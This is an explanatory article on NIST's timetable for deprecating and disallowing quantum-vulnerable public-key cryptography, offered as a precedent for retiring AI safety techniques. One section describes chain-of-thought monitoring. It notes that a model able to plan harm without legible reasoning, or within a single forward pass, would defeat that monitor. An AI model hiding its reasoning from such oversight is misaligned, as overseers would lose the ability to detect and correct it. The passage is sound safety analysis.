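# Scheduled retirement of cryptographic methods as a precedent for retiring AI safety techniques

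## Safety methods that depend on an assumption about capability

Some protection methods work only while nobody has a particular ability. The public-key cryptography that secures most internet traffic is one example. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets cryptographic standards for the federal government, has announced years ahead when it will withdraw approval from these methods. Whether anyone could also say in advance when an AI safety technique will stop being trustworthy is an open question.

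### What public-key cryptography does

Ordinary encryption is symmetric, which means the same secret key locks and unlocks a message. Both parties must therefore already share a key, but a browser and a shop's web server that have never been in contact do not share one. Public-key cryptography solves this problem by giving a party two matching keys, one to publish and one to keep private. Knowing the public key does not let anyone work out the private one.

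People use such key pairs for two purposes. *Key establishment* lets two parties agree on a shared secret key over a channel that anyone can listen to. They then use that key to encrypt their messages with a fast symmetric cipher, usually AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard). A *digital signature* proves who issued a message or program and that nobody has altered it. The holder of the private key makes the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it, as a phone does before it installs an update.

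RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, can do both jobs. A toy version fits on the back of an envelope:

1. Alice picks two primes, 5 and 11, and multiplies them to get 55.
2. She computes (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and picks a public exponent that shares no factor with 40, say 3.
3. She looks for a private exponent that gives remainder 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 40. The answer is 27, because 3 × 27 = 81 = 2 × 40 + 1.
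4. She publishes 55 and 3, and keeps everything else to herself.

Suppose Bob wants to send Alice the secret number 7. He cubes it to get 343, divides by 55, and sends the remainder, 13. Alice raises 13 to the 27th power, divides by 55, and gets the remainder 7. In real use, the secret number would supply a symmetric key. Signing uses the same arithmetic in the other order. To sign the number 13, Alice raises it to the 27th power, divides by 55, and publishes the remainder, 7. Anyone can then cube 7, divide by 55, get the remainder 13, and conclude that the signer knew the private exponent, 27.

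An eavesdropper sees 55, 3 and 13. Anyone who can factor 55 into 5 × 11 can compute 40 and then 27 as Alice did, and use 27 to read her messages and forge her signature. RSA is therefore secure only while factoring is infeasible. Factoring 55 takes a second, but deployed keys typically use a number of 2,048 bits or more, which is over 600 decimal digits. Multiplying two primes to get a number that large is still easy, but factoring the result is far beyond any ordinary computer.

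People trust that gap because for decades nobody has found a fast way to factor large numbers, but the limit of what is feasible does move. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gave the two primes of an 896-bit challenge number that he had factored with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, still put 2,048-bit keys out of reach of classical (non-quantum) computers. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, similarly reported that attacks on old 1,024-bit keys had become cheaper but that keys of 2,048 bits and above remained secure.

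RSA may also be insecure even if factoring is hard. Someone who could find the number whose cube leaves remainder 13 when divided by 55 could read Bob's message without factoring 55. *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a large reduction in the computing power needed to break "textbook" RSA, the bare form shown above without the padding that most deployed systems add, though the attack was not yet very practical.

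The other widely used family depends on a different problem, the discrete logarithm. Small numbers can again illustrate the scheme, which is called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Alice and Bob agree in public on the prime 23 and the base 5. Alice picks a secret exponent, 6, and publishes the remainder of 5⁶ on division by 23, which is 8. Bob picks 15 and publishes 19. Alice raises Bob's 19 to the power 6, Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 15, and after dividing by 23 both get the remainder 2, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who could work out which power of 5 produced the 8 could do Alice's calculation too. Finding that exponent is the discrete logarithm problem. Elliptic-curve cryptography keeps the same scheme but uses points on a curve instead of remainders. This makes the discrete logarithm much harder to compute at a given key size, so 256-bit keys are enough.

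### What a quantum computer would change

*Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* presents Peter Shor's efficient methods for both problems, which require a kind of computer that was hypothetical at the time. The number of steps they take is polynomial in the number of digits. If the polynomial were a cube, for instance, doubling the length of a key would multiply the attacker's work by eight. With classical factoring methods, the same doubling multiplies the work by an enormous factor. Longer keys have therefore been the standard answer to faster computers, but they add very little protection against Shor's algorithm.

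The attacker would need a quantum computer large and reliable enough to break the public-key cryptography in use. Cryptographers call such a machine a *cryptographically relevant quantum computer*, and none exists yet.

Symmetric ciphers are much less vulnerable to quantum attack. They do not depend on factoring or discrete logarithms, so Shor's algorithm does not work against them. The main general-purpose quantum attack is Grover's algorithm, a search method that finds the right key among N possibilities in roughly √N steps. For a 128-bit key, that means about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸, and many people have concluded that quantum computers will halve the strength of every symmetric key.

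Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, argues that this is a misreading, because the steps of Grover's algorithm have to run one after another. Splitting an ordinary key search across 65,536 machines makes it 65,536 times faster, but splitting a Grover search across as many quantum computers makes it only 256 times faster, because its running time scales with the square root of the number of keys searched. Even assuming fast, perfect machines that run for a decade without interruption, Valsorda calculates that breaking AES with a 128-bit key would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits of 724 error-corrected qubits each. By his figures, that takes some 4 × 10²³ times the quantum computing resources needed to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with Shor's algorithm. The margin is so wide that errors in his hardware assumptions hardly matter, but a newly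 discovered weakness in AES itself would, and the calculation does not cover that. NIST takes the same view of the quantum threat. In the 2024 draft of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Moody, Perlner and colleagues did not expect the migration to require new symmetric standards.

### The replacements

*Post-quantum cryptography* runs on ordinary computers and is designed to resist attacks by both ordinary and quantum computers. NIST (2024) published its first three finished standards for it in August 2024, after an eight-year effort in which cryptographers assessed 82 candidate algorithms from 25 countries.

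ML-KEM replaces RSA and Diffie–Hellman exchange, including the elliptic-curve version, for key establishment. It is a key-encapsulation mechanism, which *Recommendations for Key-Encapsulation Mechanisms* (Alagic, Barker and colleagues, 2025) breaks into three steps. Alice generates a private key and a public key. Bob uses her public key to generate a new secret key and a ciphertext, then sends her the ciphertext. Alice uses her private key to recover the same secret key from the ciphertext. Bob's message to Alice in the toy RSA example works in much the same way, but with different mathematics.

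ML-DSA replaces RSA and elliptic-curve methods for digital signatures. SLH-DSA is also a signature method, but it is based on hash functions, which reduce data of any length to a short fingerprint. NIST intends SLH-DSA as a backup in case ML-DSA proves vulnerable.

The need for a backup shows that the replacements also depend on assumptions. *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (Alagic, Dang and colleagues) relates the security of ML-KEM to a problem called Module Learning with Errors. Roughly, an attacker sees many linear equations in the same unknowns, each with a small random error, and has to recover the unknowns. School algebra would be enough if there were no errors, but the errors and the hundreds of unknowns make this a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Nobody has a practical way to solve it at the sizes the standard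 uses.

In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum algorithm for some problems of this family. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, found that the algorithm would need vastly more computation to break ML-KEM and ML-DSA than earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. The group advised organizations to continue the transition and encouraged hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. A well-built hybrid should remain secure as long as one of its components does.

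### Why encrypted data is exposed before the machine exists

Encrypted data needs the protection of ML-KEM before there is a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, meaning one that can break the encryption used today. An attacker can collect encrypted data now and read it once such a machine exists, an attack known as *harvest now, decrypt later*.

An eavesdropper who records a whole session between Alice and Bob has the public values from key establishment as well as the AES-encrypted messages that followed. Years later, the eavesdropper can use Shor's algorithm to compute the private values from the public ones, derive the AES key, and decrypt the messages without breaking AES itself. Many modern protocols use a fresh key pair for each session so that someone who steals a server's long-term key cannot read old recordings, but this does not prevent the attack because the recording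 also contains the fresh public values. Alice and Bob can switch to ML-KEM next year, but they cannot re-encrypt what someone else has already copied. The exposure is worst for information that must stay secret for a long time; Moody and colleagues give government secrets and medical records as examples.

Signature checks are different because, as Moody and colleagues put it, authentication stays secure if the algorithms and keys are secure at the moment of use. A quantum computer built later could forge new signatures, but it could not change the result of a check that a phone has already made. The exception is a device whose signature-checking code nobody can update after manufacture. If it accepts only RSA signatures, it will keep accepting them after forgery becomes possible, so its makers have to build in quantum-resistant signatures from the start if it might still be in service by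 then.

Engineers have deployed the replacement for key exchange before the one for signatures. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, found that most web servers and browsers already used ML-KEM, as did the messaging services Signal and iMessage, while ML-DSA had only begun to appear, mainly for signing software and certificates. He attributes the difference to the greater urgency of protecting against future decryption.

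### The general pattern

RSA's situation has five parts, which can also describe any method whose safety depends on what someone or something cannot do.

| Part | Meaning | For RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Method | What people rely on for protection | RSA, for key establishment and digital signatures |
| Assumption | What has to stay infeasible for the method to work | Factoring a number of 2,048 bits or more |
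| Breaking capability | The ability, of a machine or of a model, that makes the assumption false | Running Shor's algorithm on numbers of that size |
| Replacement | A method that does not need the assumption | ML-KEM for key establishment; ML-DSA or SLH-DSA for signatures |
| Lead time | The time needed to build, check and deploy the replacement | Eight years to the first standards, then probably a decade or more |

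The last entry combines the eight years NIST spent on the standards with the 10 to 20 years that, according to Moody and colleagues, full integration has historically taken after a standard is finished. The two periods overlap slightly because some companies started building before the standards were final. Even so, the lead time is so long that systems would be unprotected for years if work on a replacement began only after the breaking capability appeared.

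The table's entries for RSA are unusually clear. Its assumption is a precise mathematical statement. Shor's algorithm showed, while quantum computers were still hypothetical, that a large enough one could break RSA, so engineers can estimate the size needed and compare it with existing machines. The replacement is already in use.

An *AI safety technique* is a method used to make an AI model behave safely, or to show that it does. Some, but not all, of these techniques depend on a limit to what the model can do. One that does is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls it a fragile opportunity. The method relies on the assumption that the model cannot plan serious harm without writing the plan down legibly, so the breaking capability is the ability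 to plan such harm without legible written reasoning. A possible replacement is a second model that translates unreadable reasoning into text, and the lead time is the time needed to build and test that translator.

Developers combine evidence about techniques like this in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument can depend on a premise about what a model cannot do, just as RSA depends on large numbers being hard to factor. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists one such premise among the things still to establish: that a model cannot cause a catastrophe within a single forward pass, meaning one run of the network, which leaves no written reasoning to read. A more capable successor could make that premise false even if nobody changed the monitor, and the safety case would then no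 longer support the use it was written for.

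## NIST's retirement schedule and what its terms mean

NIST retires an algorithm by changing its approval status on a date it announces years ahead. On 27 October 2026 it published the final version of *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (NIST IR 8547), which sets the dates for RSA, Diffie–Hellman and the elliptic-curve methods. NIST will deprecate them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, and it uses both terms more narrowly than ordinary speech does.

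### The four statuses

The terms come from SP 800-131A, a NIST guideline on how federal agencies should move between algorithms when they protect sensitive but unclassified information. Moody and colleagues repeated the definitions in the November 2024 draft of IR 8547:

- *Acceptable*: NIST approves the algorithm at that key length or strength, provided users follow any guidance that goes with it.
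- *Deprecated*: people may still use the algorithm at that key length or strength, but there is some security risk. The owner of the data must examine the risk and decide whether to continue.
- *Disallowed*: NIST no longer allows the algorithm, key length or scheme for the stated purpose.
- *Legacy use*: people may use the algorithm only on information that already has its protection, for example to decrypt an old file or check an old signature.

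NIST assigns a status to an algorithm for a particular purpose. It could disallow RSA for signing new documents and still permit it, as legacy use, for checking signatures on old ones. While a method is acceptable, NIST has judged the risk for everyone, but once it is deprecated, each data owner has to judge the risk. Dustin Moody, the mathematician who leads NIST's post-quantum project, described deprecated status as "allowed but at the user's own risk" in the agency's press release, which Design & Reuse reprints as *NIST Report Provides Guidelines for Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*.

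Suppose a federal agency sets up a new web server. In 2026 it can use elliptic-curve key exchange or ML-KEM, and both are acceptable. If the server still offered only elliptic-curve exchange in 2032, it would be using a deprecated method, and the agency would have to decide whether it would matter if an eavesdropper read visitors' data years later. The agency might well accept that risk for a server that publishes weather forecasts, but probably should not for one that receives medical claims. In 2036 the method would be disallowed, whatever data the server handled. The cutoff may come sooner, because NIST also writes guidelines for particular uses of cryptography. Moody and colleagues expected some of these to set earlier dates, above all for key establishment in interactive protocols such as TLS, which secures web connections.

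A ten-year-old encrypted archive is a harder case. Typically a fast symmetric cipher encrypts the files and RSA encrypts the symmetric key, so anyone who opens the archive in 2036 has to perform an RSA decryption. Legacy use exists for this kind of operation, but the draft's table for signatures, which NAESB (a standards board for the North American energy industry) reproduced, lists only the dates for deprecation and disallowance. Moody and colleagues described "controlled legacy use" as part of the transition and left the detailed schedules to a later revision of SP 800-131A. The archive's owner can therefore expect permission to keep reading it, but would need to confirm this in the revised guideline.

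Permission to read an archive does not protect the data in it. In *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget director tells agencies to find long-lived sensitive data and re-encrypt it under keys that post-quantum methods protect.

Someone who checks the signature on a 2026 contract in 2040 cannot rely on the result alone, because a forger with a quantum computer could have made the signature a week before the check and backdated it. Legacy use of a signature method is therefore only as reliable as the independent evidence that the signature was made before such a computer existed.

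The satellite's operator has the fewest options. Suppose the satellite accepts only software updates signed with RSA, and nobody can change the code that checks signatures. Checking an update that the operator signed long ago would be legacy use. But every new update needs a new signature, and signing with RSA would be disallowed after 2035. The operator would then have to stop updating the satellite or keep signing in violation of the rules.

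None of these statuses solves the problem, so the satellite's makers need to choose a quantum-resistant check at the start. Moody and colleagues list two older hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, alongside the newer standards. The private key in these schemes is a large set of one-time keys, and the signer must never use any of them twice. NIST does not intend the schemes for general use because of this restriction, but a manufacturer that signs a few updates a year can track its used keys far more easily than a busy web server can. Vought tells agencies to identify systems already in service that cannot support post-quantum or hybrid cryptography and to prioritize them for replacement or decommissioning. That advice is reasonable for an old office server but less helpful for a satellite already in orbit.

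### The timetable, and how it changed from the draft

The final timetable has two stages, five years apart. According to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026), the interval is meant to give lower-risk systems and older technology more time to migrate. During those years an organization can keep an old system running while it pays for a replacement, provided somebody has accepted the risk. These dates come from the October report. NIST (2026) issued a further statement on 3 December about what recent research implies for cryptographic security.

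The 2024 draft had been more lenient, to a degree that depended on an algorithm's *security strength*. An algorithm has 112 bits of strength if breaking it takes about 2¹¹² operations. RSA with a 2,048-bit key has roughly that strength. In slides presented in March, Regenscheid (2026), who co-wrote the report, put RSA with a 3,072-bit key and the widely used 256-bit elliptic curve at 128 bits.

| Strength against ordinary computers | Examples | Draft, November 2024 | Final, October 2026 |
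|---|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | RSA with 2,048 bits | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | The same |
| 128 bits or more | RSA with 3,072 bits; 256-bit elliptic curves | Disallowed after 2035, with no deprecation first | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |

The lower right-hand entry has changed: in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, Ivezic (2026) reports that NIST now deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at all approved key sizes after 2030. Regenscheid's slides and NIST's annual report for fiscal year 2025 had already given one pair of dates for all the quantum-vulnerable algorithms, with no exception for longer keys.

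The draft's distinction came from an older plan. NIST had projected that it would disallow all public-key methods of 112-bit strength on 1 January 2031 because ordinary computers keep getting faster, not because of quantum computers. Under that plan, an agency using 2,048-bit RSA would have had to move to longer keys by 2031 and to post-quantum methods soon afterwards. Moody and colleagues softened the 2031 step to deprecation, with no change for longer keys, so that organizations could keep their existing keys while they moved to post-quantum methods.

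That made sense to avoid two migrations, but it was an odd way to rank the quantum risk. A quantum computer that could break 2,048-bit RSA would not be far from breaking 3,072-bit RSA. The draft would also have kept 256-bit elliptic curves fully acceptable through 31 December 2035 and disallowed them the next day. In the mailing-list discussion of Moody's announcement, *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), Mike Gardiner wrote on the day the draft came out that it was strange to treat a method as acceptable a few months before disallowing it. He asked why NIST did not mark all of these methods deprecated in 2030 or 2033. The final report does roughly what he suggested, though there is no evidence that his comment led to the change.

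Symmetric methods have a separate, much milder schedule. Those with at least 128 bits of strength remain approved. NIST has a few with 112 bits, which the draft would disallow in 2030 without deprecating them first. These are comparatively easy to replace because stronger symmetric standards have been available for years.

NIST has also stopped using bits to describe how well the new algorithms resist quantum attack, because nobody can predict the cost, speed and memory of future quantum computers accurately enough to count operations. It uses five broad categories instead, and defines each by comparison with a symmetric method whose security is easier to analyse. For instance, an algorithm is in Category 5 if breaking it is at least as hard as searching for a 256-bit AES key. Retirement dates for classical methods could once be calculated from a count of operations and an estimate of how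 fast computers improve, but the 2035 date began as a national policy goal.

### The faster track for sensitive federal systems

That goal appeared in National Security Memorandum 10, which the White House issued in May 2022 with the aim of "mitigating as much of the quantum risk as is feasible by 2035". The wording is flexible, and Moody and colleagues read it as a primary target, with some systems having to move early and others able to move late.

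On 22 June 2026 President Trump brought part of the work forward with Executive Order 14412 (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires agencies to use post-quantum cryptography in their most sensitive systems for key establishment by 31 December 2030 and for digital signatures by 31 December 2031. It covers *high-value assets*, which are information and systems that agencies have designated as such under an existing budget-office programme, and *high-impact systems*, where a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would have consequences in the top band of a federal rating scale.

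The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and manage, 90 days to issue instructions. Its director, Russell Vought, signed them two days later as memorandum M-26-15. Vought divides the migration into five phases:

| Phase | Years | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2026–2027 | List the cryptography in use, assess the risks, appoint responsible officials |
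| 2 | 2027–2028 | Run pilots and migrate some priority systems early |
| 3 | 2028–2030 | Move all priority systems to post-quantum key establishment |
| 4 | 2031 | Move all priority systems to post-quantum signatures |
| 5 | 2035 | Migrate the remaining systems |

Vought's priority list adds to the President's any other system that holds highly sensitive data or that an agency considers particularly vulnerable to quantum attack. He suggests that agencies include systems whose data will still be sensitive in 2030 and systems that use public-key methods to control who can log in. He also kept the 2022 memorandum's goal of mitigating as much quantum risk as feasible, but moved the deadline five years earlier, to the end of 2030.

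For a few years, the same algorithm will be allowed in some of an agency's systems and prohibited in others. In January 2031, a low-risk internal system may still exchange keys with elliptic curves, as a deprecated method, if its owner accepts the risk. A high-impact system in the same agency may not, because the order's first deadline will have passed, but it may continue signing with RSA until the end of that year.

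The fifth phase does not fully match the NIST schedule. Vought tells agencies to complete it by 2035, taking into account risk and what vendors sell. NIST's disallowance makes no exception for either. If no vendor sells a replacement for some specialised equipment by then, an agency could have a defensible migration plan and still be using a disallowed algorithm.

### Why signatures have a later date

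Key establishment comes first because eavesdroppers can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a quantum computer exists, an attack known as "harvest now, decrypt later." Each year of delay gives them more traffic to store, even if the computer arrives long after the migration has finished. Using RSA signatures for another year does no harm as long as no such computer exists yet.

Signatures also take longer to replace than key exchange methods. A browser and a server can agree on a new key exchange by themselves, without the user noticing. A new signature method requires changes to the systems that sign and check, and to the authorities that issue the certificates connecting keys to names. It can also require new physical tokens, such as the cards that federal employees use to log in. For this reason, Vought's memorandum gives the General Services Administration, which handles much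 federal purchasing, 60 days to set up a working group on modernizing federal identity and access systems.

Post-quantum signatures are also larger, which adds to the work of switching to them. Regenscheid's slides list 384 bytes for an RSA signature at 128-bit strength and 2,420 bytes for one from the smallest version of ML-DSA. Vought warns that signatures of this size can strain bandwidth in some uses, and that those of SLH-DSA, the backup standard, can reach tens of kilobytes. A web connection usually carries several signatures, so the extra bytes add up before the page begins to load.

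Setting the key-establishment deadline before the signature deadline makes sense only if a quantum computer arrives after both. An attacker who broke key establishment would decrypt old recordings one at a time, but one who broke signatures could issue false software updates and impersonate officials from the first day. Moody and colleagues note that agencies would then have to disable authentication that used the old algorithms. If a quantum computer appeared in the middle of 2031, a high-impact system that had met only the order's first deadline would keep its new traffic secret but still accept signatures that attackers could forge. The one-year gap between the deadlines is a compromise between urgency and workload, and neither the order nor the memorandum contains a calculation to support it.

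### Hybrid schemes

An organization that distrusts both the old mathematics and the new can use both together. Vought describes how this works for key establishment in TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol:

1. The browser sends the server two public values, one for an elliptic-curve exchange and one for ML-KEM.
2. The server answers both. Each side can now compute two shared secrets.
3. Both sides join the two secrets, for example by writing one after the other, and feed the result into a *key derivation function*, which mixes it thoroughly and produces the keys for the session.

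A hybrid key exchange derives the session keys from both an elliptic-curve secret and an ML-KEM secret. An attacker who recovers only the elliptic-curve secret with a quantum computer, or only the ML-KEM secret through a flaw in that method, cannot compute the keys. A hybrid signature works similarly. The signer signs the same message with two methods, and the recipient accepts the message only if both signatures are valid. If the recipient accepted either signature alone, the hybrid would be only as secure as the weaker method.

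During the transition, many systems will support both old and new algorithms without being hybrids in this sense. If two computers negotiate a single method for a session, the session is only as secure as that method. An attacker might interfere with the negotiation to push them towards the older method, which is known as a downgrade attack. Vought tells agencies to ensure that their devices can refuse unacceptable algorithms.

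NIST permits hybrids and leaves the choice to the people who run each system. Moody and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Two algorithms need more code than one, and complicated code is a common source of security failures. Combining two schemes safely is harder than it looks, so each combination needs its own analysis. A hybrid also usually requires a second migration later to remove the older algorithm. Vought is more skeptical and calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap".

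John Mattsson argued against this neutrality in *Deprecation timeline for quantum-vulnerable cryptography* (2024), shortly before the draft came out. He did not expect practical attacks on the mathematics of the standardized post-quantum algorithms, but he was sure there would be many on the software and hardware that run them, including *side-channel attacks*, which extract a key from signals such as timing or power use. He called combining elliptic curves with the new methods "very cheap insurance" against these implementation attacks and wanted governments to recommend it wherever possible.

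Much of this disagreement is about which code people trust. Elliptic-curve software has been attacked and repaired for many years, while the ML-KEM code in a new product may have had very little of that testing. Mattsson's argument seems stronger for web traffic, where the elliptic-curve half is already installed and takes almost no computation to run. It is weaker for small devices with little memory, or for signatures, where every extra check means more infrastructure to maintain.

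After 2035, one component of a typical hybrid, such as an elliptic-curve algorithm, will be disallowed, but the draft's rules suggest that it could stay in place as an addition that doesn't count towards compliance. NIST already let users combine a secret from one of its approved schemes with a second secret from any other source and derive the session keys from both. At the time of the draft, the approved secret had to come from a classical method and ML-KEM could supply only the second one, but Moody and colleagues planned to let ML-KEM supply the approved secret. Hybrid signatures needed only one approved component out of two. Ivezic reports that the final version confirms a route for hybrid key exchange through FIPS 140, the federal standard for testing cryptographic products.

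### What gives the dates force

FIPS 140 is one of the main ways a status in a NIST document affects what people can buy. The standard applies to *cryptographic modules*, the software libraries, chips or devices that do the calculations. An independent laboratory tests each module, and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program then certifies it. Federal agencies generally have to use validated modules to protect sensitive information. When NIST disallows an algorithm for some purpose, vendors can no longer offer it to federal customers as an approved function for that purpose, so they have a commercial reason to replace it.

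The same validation process can slow the migration, because agencies have little use for a finished post-quantum product until its module has a certificate. The President gave NIST 180 days, until 19 December 2026, to revise the programme so that validation goes faster.

Executive Order 14412 also tells the council that writes federal purchasing regulations to propose a rule requiring covered contractors to comply with NIST's standards, including the post-quantum ones, by the same deadline of 31 December 2030. The rule could affect many more organizations than the deadlines for agencies, but it is less certain, since it binds nobody until the council has considered comments and adopted a final version.

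Vought gave each agency 120 days to submit a plan with milestones, an estimate of money and staff, a risk management strategy and a description of who is responsible for what. He also required the plans to align with NIST IR 8547 or its successor. The deadline was 22 October 2026, and NIST published the final report five days later. Agencies that submitted on time therefore had only the draft to work from, which was more lenient on longer keys. Vought expected the plans to mature over time, so agencies can correct them.

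Vought also requires agencies to support TLS 1.3 by a nearer date, 2 January 2030, which an earlier executive order had set. Older versions of the protocol are much less suited to post-quantum and hybrid key exchange, so an agency that has not upgraded its servers will probably miss the later deadline too. He also asks for *cryptographic agility*, which means designing systems so that administrators can change the algorithm through a configuration file without rewriting the software. They could then respond to a flaw in ML-KEM as easily as to a change in the status of RSA.

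None of this is a penalty. The order depends on funding from Congress and gives outsiders no right they could enforce against the government in court. An agency that misses a deadline will have to explain itself to OMB. Agencies were poorly prepared in 2026. EconoTimes cites a federal audit in which none of 24 agencies had fully carried out the preparations under review. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) quotes NIST's comment that the deadlines "leave little margin".

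### Who is not bound, and what dates others have set

Federal standards bind federal agencies. NIST states in its general guideline on key management that organizations outside government may use the document voluntarily. A bank or hospital without federal contracts can therefore keep using RSA in 2036 without breaking any NIST rule, although its regulator, insurer or software suppliers may object. The order calls for agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, plan their own migrations, but it sets no deadline for those companies. The State Department is to encourage other governments to adopt the algorithms NIST has standardized.

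The deadlines in the order and the memorandum do not apply to *national security systems*, the largest exception inside the government. These include systems for intelligence work and military command. The National Security Agency (NSA) oversees them, and its director must report to the President on their migration every year until it is complete.

The NSA lists its recommended algorithms in the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite (CNSA), but absence from that list is not equivalent to a NIST status. Garrett (2026) explains in *What do we do with keys?* that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so omitting another does not imply that it is insecure. Garrett quotes a December 2026 statement in which the NSA asks organizations to look for algorithms outside both the current list and its predecessor. The statement's examples include every elliptic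 curve except the large curves P-384 and P-521. The common 256-bit curve is therefore already outside the NSA's lists, although it is acceptable under NIST's schedule until the end of 2030.

Other governments have set milestones close to the American ones or somewhat earlier. Technology companies have set some of the earliest dates, though no government required them to move so fast.

| Who set the date | What it covers | Date | Source |
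|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve methods under its standards | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 | EconoTimes |
| US President | High-value assets and high-impact federal systems | Key establishment by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 | Federal Register |
| OMB | Remaining federal systems, except national security systems | 2035 | Vought |
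| Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK | Critical government systems | Milestones between 2028 and 2030 | Coker |
| Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft | Full migration by each company | 2029 | Coker |

The rows are only roughly comparable. A milestone may mark the end of a migration or a stage in it, and a company that controls its own software can finish sooner than a government with thousands of systems from hundreds of suppliers. The companies' date still matters to everyone else, because once the main browsers and cloud services use post-quantum methods by default, much of the traffic of smaller organizations will use them too, even if those organizations don't follow NIST's guidance.

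## How a retirement date is derived and how past dates were kept

NIST set its dates for retiring RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography without knowing when a cryptographically relevant quantum computer will exist. It could do this because the right time to migrate also depends on how long data has to stay secret and how long a migration takes. Both are easier to estimate than when the quantum computer will arrive, and earlier retirements give some evidence of how long migrations take.

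### Mosca's inequality

The usual way of combining these quantities comes from Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Moody and colleagues call it Mosca's theorem, although it is only a line of arithmetic. It uses three numbers of years:

- X is how long the data must stay secret.
- Y is how long the migration takes.
- Z is how long it will be until someone has a machine that breaks the old encryption.

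An organization that starts migrating today finishes in year Y. Until then some of its messages still go out under the old encryption, and an eavesdropper can record them. The last of these messages leaves in year Y and has to stay secret until year X + Y. If the machine arrives before then, the eavesdropper can read the message while it is still sensitive. So there is a problem whenever

X + Y > Z

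and the exposure lasts for X + Y − Z years.

Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for 10 years, its migration will take 5 years, and the machine will arrive in 9. The clinic will send its last vulnerable record in year 5, and that record must stay secret until year 15. An eavesdropper can read it from year 9, so it is exposed for six years. Even a record sent today will be readable for the last of its 10 years. To avoid all exposure, the clinic would have had to start migrating six years ago and finish a year ago.

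Starting late is hard to correct because an eavesdropper already has recordings of the encrypted data. In *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, a draft revision of the NIST guideline that defines the four statuses, Barker and Roginsky (2024) advise telling users that data under weak encryption is no longer confidential, and revoking or replacing any secrets in it. This works for a password but not for information that can't be replaced, such as a medical diagnosis.

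For signatures, X is usually zero, because a check only has to be reliable at the moment someone makes it. With the same Y and Z, X + Y is 0 + 5 = 5, which is less than 9, so nobody can forge a signature that the organization still accepts. The organization could even wait four years before starting to migrate, which is why a later deadline for signatures can be reasonable.

The zero is a simplification, though. In the mailing-list discussion of Moody's announcement of the 2024 draft, Mike Ounsworth pointed out that computers still run program files built in 2008. Anyone who checks such a file's signature today relies on a signature that has had to last for many years. Ounsworth suggested that NIST mention "eventual forgery of long-lived signed data" alongside harvest now, decrypt later.

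Y can also be much longer for signatures than for encryption. In the same discussion, John Mattsson of Ericsson asked why a colleague's internet-connected toaster should follow the same timetable as systems that guard highly classified data. He argued that the toaster would need new signatures only once a quantum computer able to break the old ones existed, and that the first such computers would be so expensive that their owners would use them on more valuable targets. Sebastien Riou of PQShield, which sells post-quantum security, replied that a few minutes on such a computer would be enough to recover the manufacturer's signing key. An attacker could then install malicious software on every toaster of that model and switch them all on and off together to strain the power grid.

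Riou's stronger point is that this migration may be slower than any other, because nobody can make households replace their toasters. If it takes 15 years and the machine arrives in 9, attackers can forge updates for six years, which is as long as the clinic's exposure even though X is zero. Mattsson is right that one toaster matters less than a classified archive, but his argument for waiting holds only if Y is short, which it isn't for consumer devices.

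### How much the date depends on the machine

Z is the most uncertain of the three numbers, so the table varies Z while holding Y at 5 years to show how much the decision changes.

| Z (years until the machine) | Encrypted data with X = 10 | Signatures with X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Start now; 12 years of exposure | Start now; 2 years of possible forgery |
| 9 | Start now; 6 years of exposure | Could wait 4 years |
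| 12 | Start now; 3 years of exposure | Could wait 7 years |
| 15 | Start now; no exposure | Could wait 10 years |
| 20 | Could wait 5 years | Could wait 15 years |
| 30 | Could wait 15 years | Could wait 25 years |

For encrypted data, the advice is the same for every Z up to 15. Two people who disagree about whether the machine is 3 or 15 years away could still agree that the clinic should start now. They would disagree about how much harm is already unavoidable, but that doesn't affect the decision.

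More realistic numbers widen this range. Moody and colleagues say that past cryptographic migrations have taken over a decade and that this one will probably take at least as long. With Y = 10 and X = 10, the clinic should start now if the machine is up to 20 years away. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that some experts expect the machine within 10 to 20 years, so the clinic should start now whichever end of that range is right.

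This stops being true when X is small. An organization whose data loses its value after a year has X + Y = 11, which is below most of the 10-to-20-year range, so whether it can wait depends almost entirely on the forecast. The same is true of most signatures, and the right-hand column of the table changes with every row.

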